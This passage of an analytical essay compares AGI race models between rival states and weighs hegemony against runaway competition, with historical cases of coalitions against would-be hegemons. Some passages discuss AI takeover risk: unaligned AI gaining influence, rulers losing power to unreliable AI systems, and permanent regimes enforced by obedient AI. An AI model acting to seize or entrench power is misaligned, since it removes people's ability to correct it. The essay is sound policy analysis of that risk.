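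More generally, each country has two thresholds. Above its cooperation threshold it pauses if its rival pauses, and above its unilateral threshold it pauses even if its rival races. If Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s is the safety level of a racing country (0.85) and B is (1 − s)/σ, the thresholds are

cooperation: C = [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1

unilateral: C = [sW/(1 − s)] × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1.

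Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to distinguish four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, a cost of 2 can lead to three different worlds:

| Gap Δ | Frontrunner's thresholds (cooperation, unilateral) | Laggard's thresholds (cooperation, unilateral) | World if C = 2 |
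|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6, 8.9 | 1.6, 8.9 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 4.3 | 2.8, 13.4 | Preemption |
| 0.2 | below 0, 1.4 | 3.6, 16.4 | Subversion |

At a cost of 10, all three rows become Safe Harmony. Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to race is strongest when countries are level, but the table shows that a moderate gap can also destroy trust. The laggard will probably lose if both pause, so it has more to gain from racing. In this model, a larger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and its rival less willing.

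Lowering the prize, W, lowers every threshold. For level countries, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cooperation threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one country always wins. The parameter works more like luck, because raising it makes extra speed matter less.

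The 15% risk is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but they also want to count outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. They cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. None of these figures measures the extra risk a country takes by racing instead of pausing. If that extra risk were 5%, the cooperation threshold for countries that are level in the race would be 2.9. If it were 30%, the threshold would be 0.6.

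Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but a government can found a safety institute and still think that losing to its rival would be worse than the risk of racing. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is currently limited room for a pause.

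### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose whether to accelerate or be careful. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, the harm from a catastrophe. A careful country facing one that accelerates still has a chance x of coming first.

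A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4. If c is higher, mutual care is stable, but so is mutual acceleration. Once one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does, so holding back only lowers the other's chance of coming first.

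Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleaker conclusion from this. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and a country either deploys AGI or lets its rival do so. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, both countries lose D. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

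follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. With I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0, a country prefers to go first once AGI is worth more than 20. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects a loss. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 20 and raises the upper limit to 1,020.

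A nuclear standoff is different because a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a better reason to wait. With AGI, waiting gives no protection from a rival's mistake. The pressure to go first is even stronger if each country thinks it is the more careful one. If a country gives its own AGI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, and D is 100, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Both countries can believe they are the safer one, and the worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more they want to go first.

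Tan's result depends on comparing two deployments that would happen at the same moment. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, so π would rise if both countries waited, but the comparison doesn't include mutual waiting. Both countries can wait in Abraham and colleagues' game, where they choose before the race starts. A government in the situation Tan describes thinks its rival is about to deploy regardless of what the government does. Further warnings about AI risk won't change its choice, but evidence that the rival is holding back might. This is a good reason to work on verification before either side has something to deploy.

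### How long an agreement could last

Even if two countries want to pause, each needs enough time to react if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

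In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is the lead time multiplied by (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A ratio of about 3.9 makes the catch-up time twice the lead time. Nobody has measured this ratio. Gan took a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying would reconcile them. In the full model, copying would have to account for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

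The agreement weakens because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, a country that cheats after two years has 16 times as much as it had at the start, and Gan assumes this makes its research four times as productive. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, although the capability gap hasn't changed.

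Gan then asks whether monitoring could still deter both countries from secretly breaking a pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

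As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and that costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is all it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed price, the agreement becomes too expensive when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Assumption | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
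|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, still six months behind | None |
| Level countries, 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Level countries, six-month lead is decisive | None |

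The last rows are discouraging for a world of near equals because, if two countries are level, cheating puts one ahead at once, and the other has time to respond only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan's main example also treats the follower's overtaking of the frozen leader as decisive. In the model, however, a leader that resumes on schedule after a three-year pause still reaches the final level of capability first. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout isn't decisive and the main reason to fear cheating disappears.

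Gan's estimates of catastrophe use example figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. These include 18 months from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, and a 75% chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to make safe. With these figures, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A two-year mutual pause reduces it to 7% if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's program, but only to 79% if both programs run to completion. Most of the pause's benefit therefore depends on the winner being able to make its rival's AI harmless. That would take considerable power over the rival, so the safest result in the model may be close to hegemony.

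A leader that slows down alone can increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader caps its own monthly risk while the follower races. The total chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows most near the end and the follower catches up when both have highly dangerous systems. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%, provided that the first to finish ends the danger. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would extend the pause the leader could take from 12 to about 15 months, but it would also help a leader that did not intend to pause.

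### Sabotage and repeated play

Countries can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the US and China as able to sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Adding cumulative dangers to the model, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI, could create conditions for cooperation.

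Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can help. In one version of their game, both countries develop carefully until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and, until it arrives, the countries are better off when both are careful than when both accelerate. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because AGI's arrival ends the game and leaves no time for punishment.

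Repetition may therefore help early in a race and do little near the end. Its effect also depends on whether the rivals gain from leaving each other alone. If each side benefits from damaging the other in every round, more rounds mean more chances to do damage. An agreement that limits only the speed of development wouldn't solve that problem.

### If winning brings no lasting prize

Each of these models except Root's has a number for the advantage of winning, so one can remove that advantage and see what the model predicts without it. In Gan's model, the number is the value of strategic control, which is 4 in the main example, compared with 1 for survival without control.

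| Model | Change that removes the prize | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | e = 0 | Complete safety by every team is an equilibrium |
| Roussel and colleagues | W = 0 | Both countries pause, at any gap and any cost of catastrophe |
| Abraham and colleagues, single round | A = B | Mutual care is stable, and accelerating never brings a gain |
| Tan | S = 0.5 | Neither country has a reason to deploy before the other |
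| Gan | Control is worth 0 | Both countries pause without any monitoring |

Rivals could slow down even if there were still some prize for winning. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, secretly advancing stops being tempting when control is worth less than 2. In the example of Tan's model with D at 100, the suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45%. Sharing the benefits of AGI could therefore reduce the pressure to race even if one country clearly came first, provided the loser believed the winner would keep its promise.

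Root's first game ends in mutual sabotage even without wonder weapons. Taking away a decisive weapon would remove one source of instability, but this result suggests it wouldn't be enough to make the rivals cooperate.

The growth models suggest that a lead may fade. If governments and companies believed this, the race models would predict much less racing. But a government that expects the winner to dominate will race even if its lead would fade. The race models mostly assume that both sides know the payoffs and agree on them. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although, as Roussel and colleagues note, elections can push a government towards short-term choices that conflict with the national interest. Companies also have their own reasons to race, and several compete within the same country.

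Competition can also continue without any final prize. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, suppose that each country keeps to one strategy until AGI arrives, that the catastrophe cost is 1, and that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Even if coming second is worth as much as coming first, the countries won't both stay careful if accelerating earns more than about 0.11 extra per round. The further off AGI seems, the smaller the profit needed to keep a country accelerating. So evidence that no one can win permanently would weaken the case for expecting a race to hegemony, but it wouldn't rule out runaway competition for ordinary profits.

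## Philosophical arguments about which outcome would be worse

In the race models, how bad it is to lose is an assumption, but a government deciding whether to hold back a leader or spread its technology has to estimate it. Philosophers and economists who have tried to do so have mostly looked very far ahead. A hegemon might rule for millions of years, and competition might take a long time to wear away what people care about.

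### Competition at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what unrestrained competition would favour in an extreme case, the settlement of space. In his model, colonists settle an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" that try to settle the next one. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists want different things and act independently. After long enough, the leading edge will consist of colonists who expand at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever their ancestors wanted.

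Suppose a colony has built up resources R. If launch equipment takes a fixed amount F and each seed takes C, the colony can launch N = (R − F)/C seeds. If one in A seeds survives the journey, each colony founds G = N/A new ones on average. Colonies with G above 1 could aim for more distant stars, or launch sooner, and still leave a successor. Those that did would pull ahead and become the new frontier. At a stable frontier, each colony uses all its resources to launch seeds and covers as much distance per unit of time as it can while keeping G at 1, so that an average of one seed survives.

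A colony that spends some of its resources on things its members enjoy can fall behind those that don't. Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and loses nine in ten over each unit of distance. It can aim three units away and expect one survivor. A neighbour that spends half its resources on enjoyment launches 500 seeds and can aim only 2.7 units away. If colonies take much longer to grow than seeds take to fly, the neighbour advances 10% more slowly. After ten generations it is three units behind, a full hop for its rival, and others have taken the oases in front of it.

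Competition in this model would leave large quiet regions with vast unused resources, because Hanson expected very few colonists to stay far behind the frontier. He also called his assumptions reasonable but not the only reasonable ones. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The selection effect also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they make short hops, while settlers who travel long distances in one go would have few. If the first probes flew straight to distant galaxies, the values of whoever launched them would matter more than selection along the way.

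### An economy with nobody to enjoy it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applies the same reasoning to minds. In its scenario, people exist as software and can copy themselves, so whoever earns more can afford more copies. They might replace parts of their own thinking with standard modules that work better, until what remained was no longer conscious, leaving a rich and complex economy with nobody to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but have given up play, art and idle conversation because these take time and no longer bring any advantage.

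Bostrom's remedy was a singleton that would use taxes and subsidies to change which ways of life are profitable. It would have to be in place before the ruthless competitors became too strong to control.

Both of his scenarios assume that the things people value are a disadvantage in competition. That may not be true of consciousness. If any mind that can plan and represent itself is conscious, competition that favors capable minds will produce conscious ones. Pleasure seems less likely to survive, since a worker could pursue goals efficiently without enjoying anything. Concern for the weak is probably the least likely to survive, because the weak have little to offer in return. So a world shaped by competition might contain some value, but also a great deal of suffering.

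### Several ways for good values to lose

People will almost certainly become uncompetitive as workers once machines can do every job better and more cheaply, but human values won't necessarily lose out. A pensioner who doesn't know how to invest can still live off a fund and pay for a grandchild's schooling, because a manager does the work according to the pensioner's wishes. AI systems could work for people in much the same way. Good values might still be at a disadvantage for other reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

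| Source of the disadvantage | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of alignment | Building an AI that maximises sales is easier than building one that cares about customers | Better technical methods |
| Negative-sum conflict | Two states each spend a fifth of their output on weapons that cancel out | An agreement that both can verify |
| Moral restraint | One company refuses to deceive people and its rivals don't | The same rule for all of them |
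| Values that only seek growth | An actor burns whatever it captures to capture more, and wants nothing else | Stopping such actors from arising or growing |

Alexander's account of multipolar traps doesn't separate negative-sum conflict from growth-seeking values very clearly. In a negative-sum conflict, both sides would be better off with an agreement, so the difficulty is making one they can trust. An actor that wants only to grow has no use for the resources an agreement would save. It also likes having weapons, so it gains nothing from a treaty that limits them.

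Growth-seeking values are therefore the best philosophical argument for something close to hegemony, because someone would have to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating an actor with those values and letting it grow. That requires foresight and a lot of control over what others build, and a body with that much control could easily use it to suppress harmless experiments or its own critics. The amount of control needed depends on how many kinds of actor are dangerous. If only a narrow class of AI systems is dangerous, inspectors could look for those and leave everyone else alone.

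No such actor exists yet, at least in pure form. The more immediate concern is that companies and states may drift from treating growth as a means to treating it as an end, because those that make this shift tend to expand.

### Copying the winner's strategy

The usual reply is that anyone can follow a winning strategy, whatever their goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that a group of humans could match any strategy an unaligned AI of similar size might use to gain influence over the distant future, and gain about as much. It covers only "flexible" influence, which its holder can later use for many different ends.

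The term comes from a proof about certain symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible. The reply depends heavily on a similar symmetry, since it works only if good actors can do whatever bad actors can.

Settling space may come close to that condition. A civilisation that wanted happy lives could launch almost the same probes as one that wanted only to expand, with an added instruction to stop at the edge of the reachable universe and use what they had taken for something worthwhile. The instruction would add almost no mass compared with the engines and fuel. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe puts more distant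 galaxies out of reach, so the race would end before the delay became significant. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction from copying mistakes.

On Earth, good values may be a much greater competitive disadvantage, because people need some of the benefits now. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on its members and so grows by 9%. The second group's share of the total falls from 50% to about 29% after a hundred years and about 1% after five hundred. It would keep its 50% share if it could postpone all its spending until the competition ended. Living people can't wait that long for everything they need, but the loss is tolerable if the competition is short.

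The reply also assumes that actors can defend what they have with a small part of their resources. If attack is much easier than defence, they have to keep arming for as long as the rivalry lasts and never get to spend their gains. Other asymmetries are harder to quantify. Good actors may refuse to win through tyranny or forced labour, and they have fragile human bodies to protect. They may also spend more on keeping their successors faithful to their values, and lose time checking whether they are making a mistake.

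Commenting on Christiano's post, Dai doubted that people could take full advantage of a powerful assistant. They might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it, and an AI that respected their mistakes would do worse than a rival that didn't have to. Dai added that people who care little about the distant future would leave more of it to AI systems that care a lot. Christiano replied that by respecting people's preferences he meant the ones they would have on reflection, including a wish to gain influence they could use later. He agreed that people might neglect the long term, or hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

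Dai also suggested that if strategy-stealing is too hard, it might make more sense to seek a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AIs, or to get the world's governments to coordinate. Someone who thinks good values can't compete therefore has a reason to prefer hegemony, while someone who thinks they can has much less need for it.

### Competition as a source of good values

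A more optimistic argument is that competition produced the values people now want to protect. A long and harsh struggle for survival left humans with friendship, curiosity and a sense of fairness. Affection helps partners stay together and support each other. Anger at cheats makes cheating less profitable. Groups that work together usually beat individuals who don't, so cooperation has evolved many times in different species.

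Fierce competition doesn't always lead to uniformity either. A great many species of plankton coexist in fairly uniform water, even though they compete for the same light. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Coalitions against a rising power work similarly.

These mechanisms depend on particular conditions. With the payoffs given earlier for two AI developers, if each threatens to rush forever once the other rushes, being careful is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. But if one developer is so strong that the other's response doesn't affect it, the threat gives it no reason to be careful.

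Advanced AI could remove several of these conditions. Moral rules such as "don't steal" are partly shortcuts for people who can't work out the consequences of each theft. An AI that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it might not need such shortcuts. AI systems that could inspect each other's workings might cooperate perfectly without anything like trust or loyalty, and some might merge instead of trading.

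Even where cooperation survives, it may be only among AI systems. Competition rewards kindness towards those who can help or retaliate, and if people can do neither, the argument gives no reason to expect that they will be treated kindly. Humans evolved under these pressures and keep billions of animals in factory farms. So competition may well preserve some recognisable values while excluding most humans from their benefits.

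### Losing influence without an enemy

People could lose control of a competitive world without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to consider what people want.

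If a company's managers insist on reading every contract, which takes a day, they may lose business to a competitor that lets an AI system sign within seconds. If the losses continue, shareholders will replace the managers or the company will fail, even if the managers sincerely believe that people should stay in charge and the competitor intends no harm to human control. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment needs no deliberate scheme, since competition lets people who adapt displace those who resist.

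They compare the state to a rentier state, which lives off oil or another resource instead of taxing its people's work. Such a government can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their labour. If most public revenue came from AI companies, many more governments would be in that position. Elections might continue, but people would have less to withhold if a government ignored the results. Changes in one area would also worsen the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-made media can persuade voters that nothing is wrong.

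The argument applies even if every AI does what its owner asks. Better alignment in that sense would help each owner compete and could speed up the process. People who own shares would have some protection, because they would still receive income from an automated economy. But their ownership depends on the law, and the government enforcing it would have less reason to listen to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, because mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted, or reduce the spending that companies rely on to fund investment. An interruption in one country would do less good if others carried on, so the scenarios are more convincing for a world of close rivals than for one where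 a single government could stop the process.

### How a regime could become permanent

The case against hegemony starts from how long it could last. Past regimes have ended because rulers died and their successors had different goals, officials disobeyed, soldiers changed sides, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes, so an institution might pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

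Such a regime would first need to preserve its goals. Digital records make this possible because a computer can compare several copies and repair any that differ. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a year, then with three copies and an annual check, the chance that most of them are wrong is about three in a million. With five copies it is about one in a hundred million. Extra copies cost little, so the regime could make this risk as low as it liked, except for the risk from events that damage many copies at once.

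Preserving a text isn't enough, since people have read the same constitutions and scriptures in very different ways. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could also store AI systems that understood its founders' intentions, or digital copies of the founders, and consult a fresh copy whenever a question came up. That copy's views would not have drifted, because it would not have lived through the intervening years.

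The regime would also need people or machines to carry out its decisions. A dictator today depends on thousands of officers who might refuse an order. Reliably obedient AI systems could do the work of police, soldiers and civil servants, and watch for plots among the remaining humans. If the regime covered the whole world, no outside power could overthrow it.

The technical part of this argument seems sound, provided that alignment works well enough for the regime to trust its AI systems. A founder with unreliable systems might lose power to them, and the permanent ruler would then be an AI. Whether a founder would want every detail fixed is less clear. One who allowed later generations to revise the rules could create a stable government without locking in its policies. Several powers could also use the same methods together to make a treaty or a bill of rights permanent, so how bad permanence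 is depends on what is made permanent.

### Betting on one set of values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against the view that any ruler with superintelligent advisers would work out what was good and do it, and that it therefore wouldn't matter much who won. It reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts held this view. For the view to be right, most people would have to reach the same moral conclusions after reflection, and those conclusions would have to be accurate. People would also have to want to act on them.

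Present agreement on morality gives only weak support for this. Most people want health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences will both want to cure malaria. With enough technology they would start to disagree, because a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might include hardly any preferences.

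People have also done little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same place in directions five degrees apart. After ten metres they are less than a metre apart, but after a hundred miles they are almost nine miles apart. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but they could also take people much further along different paths, particularly if people chose different kinds of adviser or altered their own minds.

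A ruler also has to want the right answer. Someone may be devoted to a nation or a religion without wishing to know whether that devotion is justified. Such a person wouldn't change course even if they learned that something else was better, and might never ask the advisers. Social pressure currently makes up for some of this indifference. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government. A hegemon would face no comparable pressure, so its good behaviour before taking power is weaker evidence of how it would rule than it seems.

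Much of the world's moral progress happened because mistreated groups could protest, strike and persuade, so that progress is weaker evidence than it may seem that a future ruler will have better values than past ones. Chickens can do none of those things, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be unable to either, if their designers made them content to serve. A single ruler, or the parties to any compromise, would have to notice such wrongs without pressure from the victims.

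Moral diversity is a reason against having one ruler, but dividing control among moral views alone lowers the risk without raising the expected value. Suppose there are four moral views, exactly one is right, and nobody knows which. If one view, chosen at random, controls everything, there is a 25% chance of getting all the available value and a 75% chance of getting none. If each view controls a quarter of the world, a quarter of the value is guaranteed. The expected value is 25% of the total in both cases.

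Trade raises the average. One group may care most about preventing suffering on Earth, while another cares most about building new societies elsewhere. Each can give up something it values little in return for something it values a lot. If trade let every group achieve 60% of what it wanted, the divided world would be worth 60% for certain, more than twice the expected value of a randomly chosen ruler. Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a near-best future is partial agreement combined with trade or compromise, though only under the right conditions.

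Runaway competition is unlikely to provide those conditions. Rivals who can't trust each other make fewer trades, and some will threaten to destroy what others value to get their way. So this is an argument for a cooperative multipolar world. It supports runaway competition over hegemony only if competition is more likely to lead to such a world.

The gap between an ordinary good future and the best possible one may also be very large. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survived, would have an expected value of less than 1% of what it could be, and later raised the estimate to 5–10%. If estimates like these are right, a comfortable dictatorship could still lose nearly all of the future's potential value. People who find them implausible, or who think a peaceful and prosperous world would already achieve most of what matters, have less reason to object to a mild hegemon.

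### Whether secure power makes better rulers

Some of the worst things rulers do come from fear of losing power. They execute possible rivals, start wars to stay popular, and take what they can while they still rule. The economist Mancur Olson made the economic side of this argument by comparing a roving bandit, who steals everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who takes only part so there is something left to tax next year.

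Suppose a ruler can build a road that costs 1 and brings in 0.2 a year in tax. If the ruler has an even chance of surviving each year, the expected total revenue is only 0.2, and the road isn't worth building. If the chance is 95%, the expected total revenue is 3.8. On this account, security makes a selfish ruler behave more like a good one, and a hegemon has the most security a ruler can have.

However, Olson's bandit needs productive subjects. A ruler whose machines do all the work can build roads for the machines but has no financial reason to keep people healthy or educated. Full automation removes the incentive that made a ruler's security good for subjects, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state. Security would then mostly give rulers the freedom to act on whatever values they already had.

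Even a slightly benevolent ruler might give people enough for a decent life. If output grew to a thousand times today's level and the ruler gave 1% of it to the population, people would share ten times the world's present income. A ruler with a taste for cruelty or a religious mission could act on it with an equally small share of output.

Power can also make people worse. A ruler surrounded by flatterers hears little criticism, and one who can't lose an election or a war may not find out that a policy has failed. AI advisers might be more honest than courtiers, if the ruler allowed it. Someone who wins a race by taking risks that others refused, or who purges every possible opponent, is also probably not a typical member of the public. The years just before power is secure may be the most repressive, because the ruler still has something to fear. No past dictator was as secure as an AI-backed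 hegemon could be, so the hegemon might behave better or worse than they did.

A better-supported claim for hegemony is Bostrom's point that a singleton could end destructive rivalry. This benefit doesn't depend on the ruler becoming a better person, since even a selfish hegemon would rather not waste resources on fighting. But rivals could get the same benefit from an agreement they trusted, perhaps enforced by a democratic coalition. Hegemony has a clear advantage only where agreements fail, as they would with actors that seek only growth.

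### Comparing the two outcomes

Competition seems easier to reverse than hegemony, which is a reason to prefer it. Rivals who come to regret their race can still make an agreement later, while the subjects of a locked-in regime can't change it unless it lets them. But competition can end in hegemony, in which case it has only delayed that danger. Competition may also become irreversible, since people who gradually lose their influence can't easily regain it, and nobody can recall probes launched at close to the speed of light. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to choose competition only while someone can still use those options.

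The range of possible outcomes is probably wider under hegemony. One ruler's character could determine whether the result is a near-ideal society or deliberate cruelty that no one can escape. Under competition, the outcome depends on many actors' decisions, which makes extremes less likely, although competitive pressures could push all of those decisions in the same bad direction. This difference in range doesn't matter to someone who cares only about expected value, but someone who gives priority to avoiding the worst outcomes would need to compare the probability of a cruel hegemon with that of a war or of rivals carrying out their threats. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities.

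Competition usually gives more people a say, but perhaps not many more. A race between five AI companies gives a say to five sets of leaders and whoever can influence them. Most of humanity might have as little say in that race as under a single elected government that had become a hegemon. Future digital workers, who could be the majority, might have no say in either case.

The number of beings who exist matters too. Suppose competition leads to a trillion digital workers whose lives are each worth 1, while a hegemon would choose to have ten billion people whose lives are each worth 50. The competitive world then has twice the total welfare but one-fiftieth of the average. If the workers' lives are each worth −1 instead, the competitive world is much worse by both measures. Philosophers disagree about whether total or average welfare matters, and nobody knows what a digital worker's life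 would be like.

Which outcome seems worse also depends on who is judging. An American official may picture American hegemony and find it tolerable, while a Chinese official would see the same outcome as defeat. Both would do better to judge hegemony as if they didn't know who the hegemon would be. People also differ in how much they care about the distant future. Someone concerned mainly with the next fifty years will care far more about repression, war and unemployment than about who settles other galaxies, and will find the arguments from Hanson and Bostrom much less persuasive.

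Even a rough comparison of the two outcomes can affect policy choices. The open-weight release described earlier was worthwhile only if hegemony would be more than twice as bad as runaway competition. Suppose a cooperative multipolar world is worth 100 and an empty world 0. Someone who values hegemony at 20 and runaway competition at 30 thinks hegemony is worse, but should still oppose the release, because the loss from hegemony (80) is less than twice the loss from runaway competition (70). With hegemony at 20, the release is worthwhile only if runaway competition is worth more than 60. Even with hegemony at 0, runaway competition would have to be worth more than 50. Supporting the release on these grounds therefore requires being fairly optimistic about runaway competition or thinking that hegemony would be worse than an empty world.

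## Historical cases of dominance and rivalry

Historians can at least look up how long rivals have taken to combine against a leader, and what a country has done when it alone had a weapon that looked decisive. The growth and race models treat both as unknowns. States have also competed for thousands of years, so there is some evidence on whether competition made their people's lives worse.

### Coalitions against would-be hegemons

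Napoleon took power in France in November 1799, and almost fourteen years passed before Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria all fought him at once. There had been coalitions against France since 1792, but at least one of the four was always missing. Prussia stayed neutral when Austria and Russia fought in 1805, and accepted Hanover from Napoleon that winter. Austria stayed out when Prussia and Russia fought in 1806. When Austria tried again in 1809, Russia was France's ally. The four powers joined forces only after Napoleon lost most of an army of around 600,000 men in Russia in 1812. He abdicated in April 1814 and lost again at Waterloo the following year.

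The Axis powers met a broad coalition sooner. Britain and France declared war on Germany in September 1939, but the Soviet Union had just agreed to divide Poland with Hitler, and the US stayed out. Both entered the war in 1941 because Germany attacked the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the US. In January 1942, 26 governments promised not to make a separate peace.

| Bid for dominance | Start of expansion | Broad coalition | Time between |
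|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic France | Napoleon takes power, November 1799 | August 1813 | 13 years 9 months |
| Japan | Occupation of Manchuria, September 1931 | January 1942 | 10 years 4 months |
| Nazi Germany | Annexation of Austria, March 1938 | January 1942 | 3 years 10 months |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting from France's first conquests in 1792 would add seven years to the French case, and counting from Germany's march into the Rhineland in 1936 would add two to the German one.

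*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) explains why coalitions against a would-be hegemon tend to form late. Every threatened state gains if someone stops the hegemon, so each would rather leave the effort to the others. States are also unsure who the main threat is. In the 1930s many British and French politicians feared the Soviet Union at least as much as Germany. An expanding power can exploit these doubts by offering a potential enemy a share of the gains, as Napoleon did with Hanover and Hitler with eastern Poland.

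All three bids eventually failed. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes a "seemingly ironclad rule" that modern hegemons provoke coalitions and lose to them. But the evidence for that rule comes from the period since about 1500, and mostly from Europe. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight studies of older or non-European systems, including the ancient Middle East, India, China and the Mediterranean, to see whether it held there. They found that these systems repeatedly ended in hegemony. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all overcame rivals who could have stopped them by acting together earlier.

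Those results should be discounted somewhat, because Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it. Some of these empires were therefore not hegemons in the strict sense. Rome, for example, still had the Parthian Empire on its eastern border.

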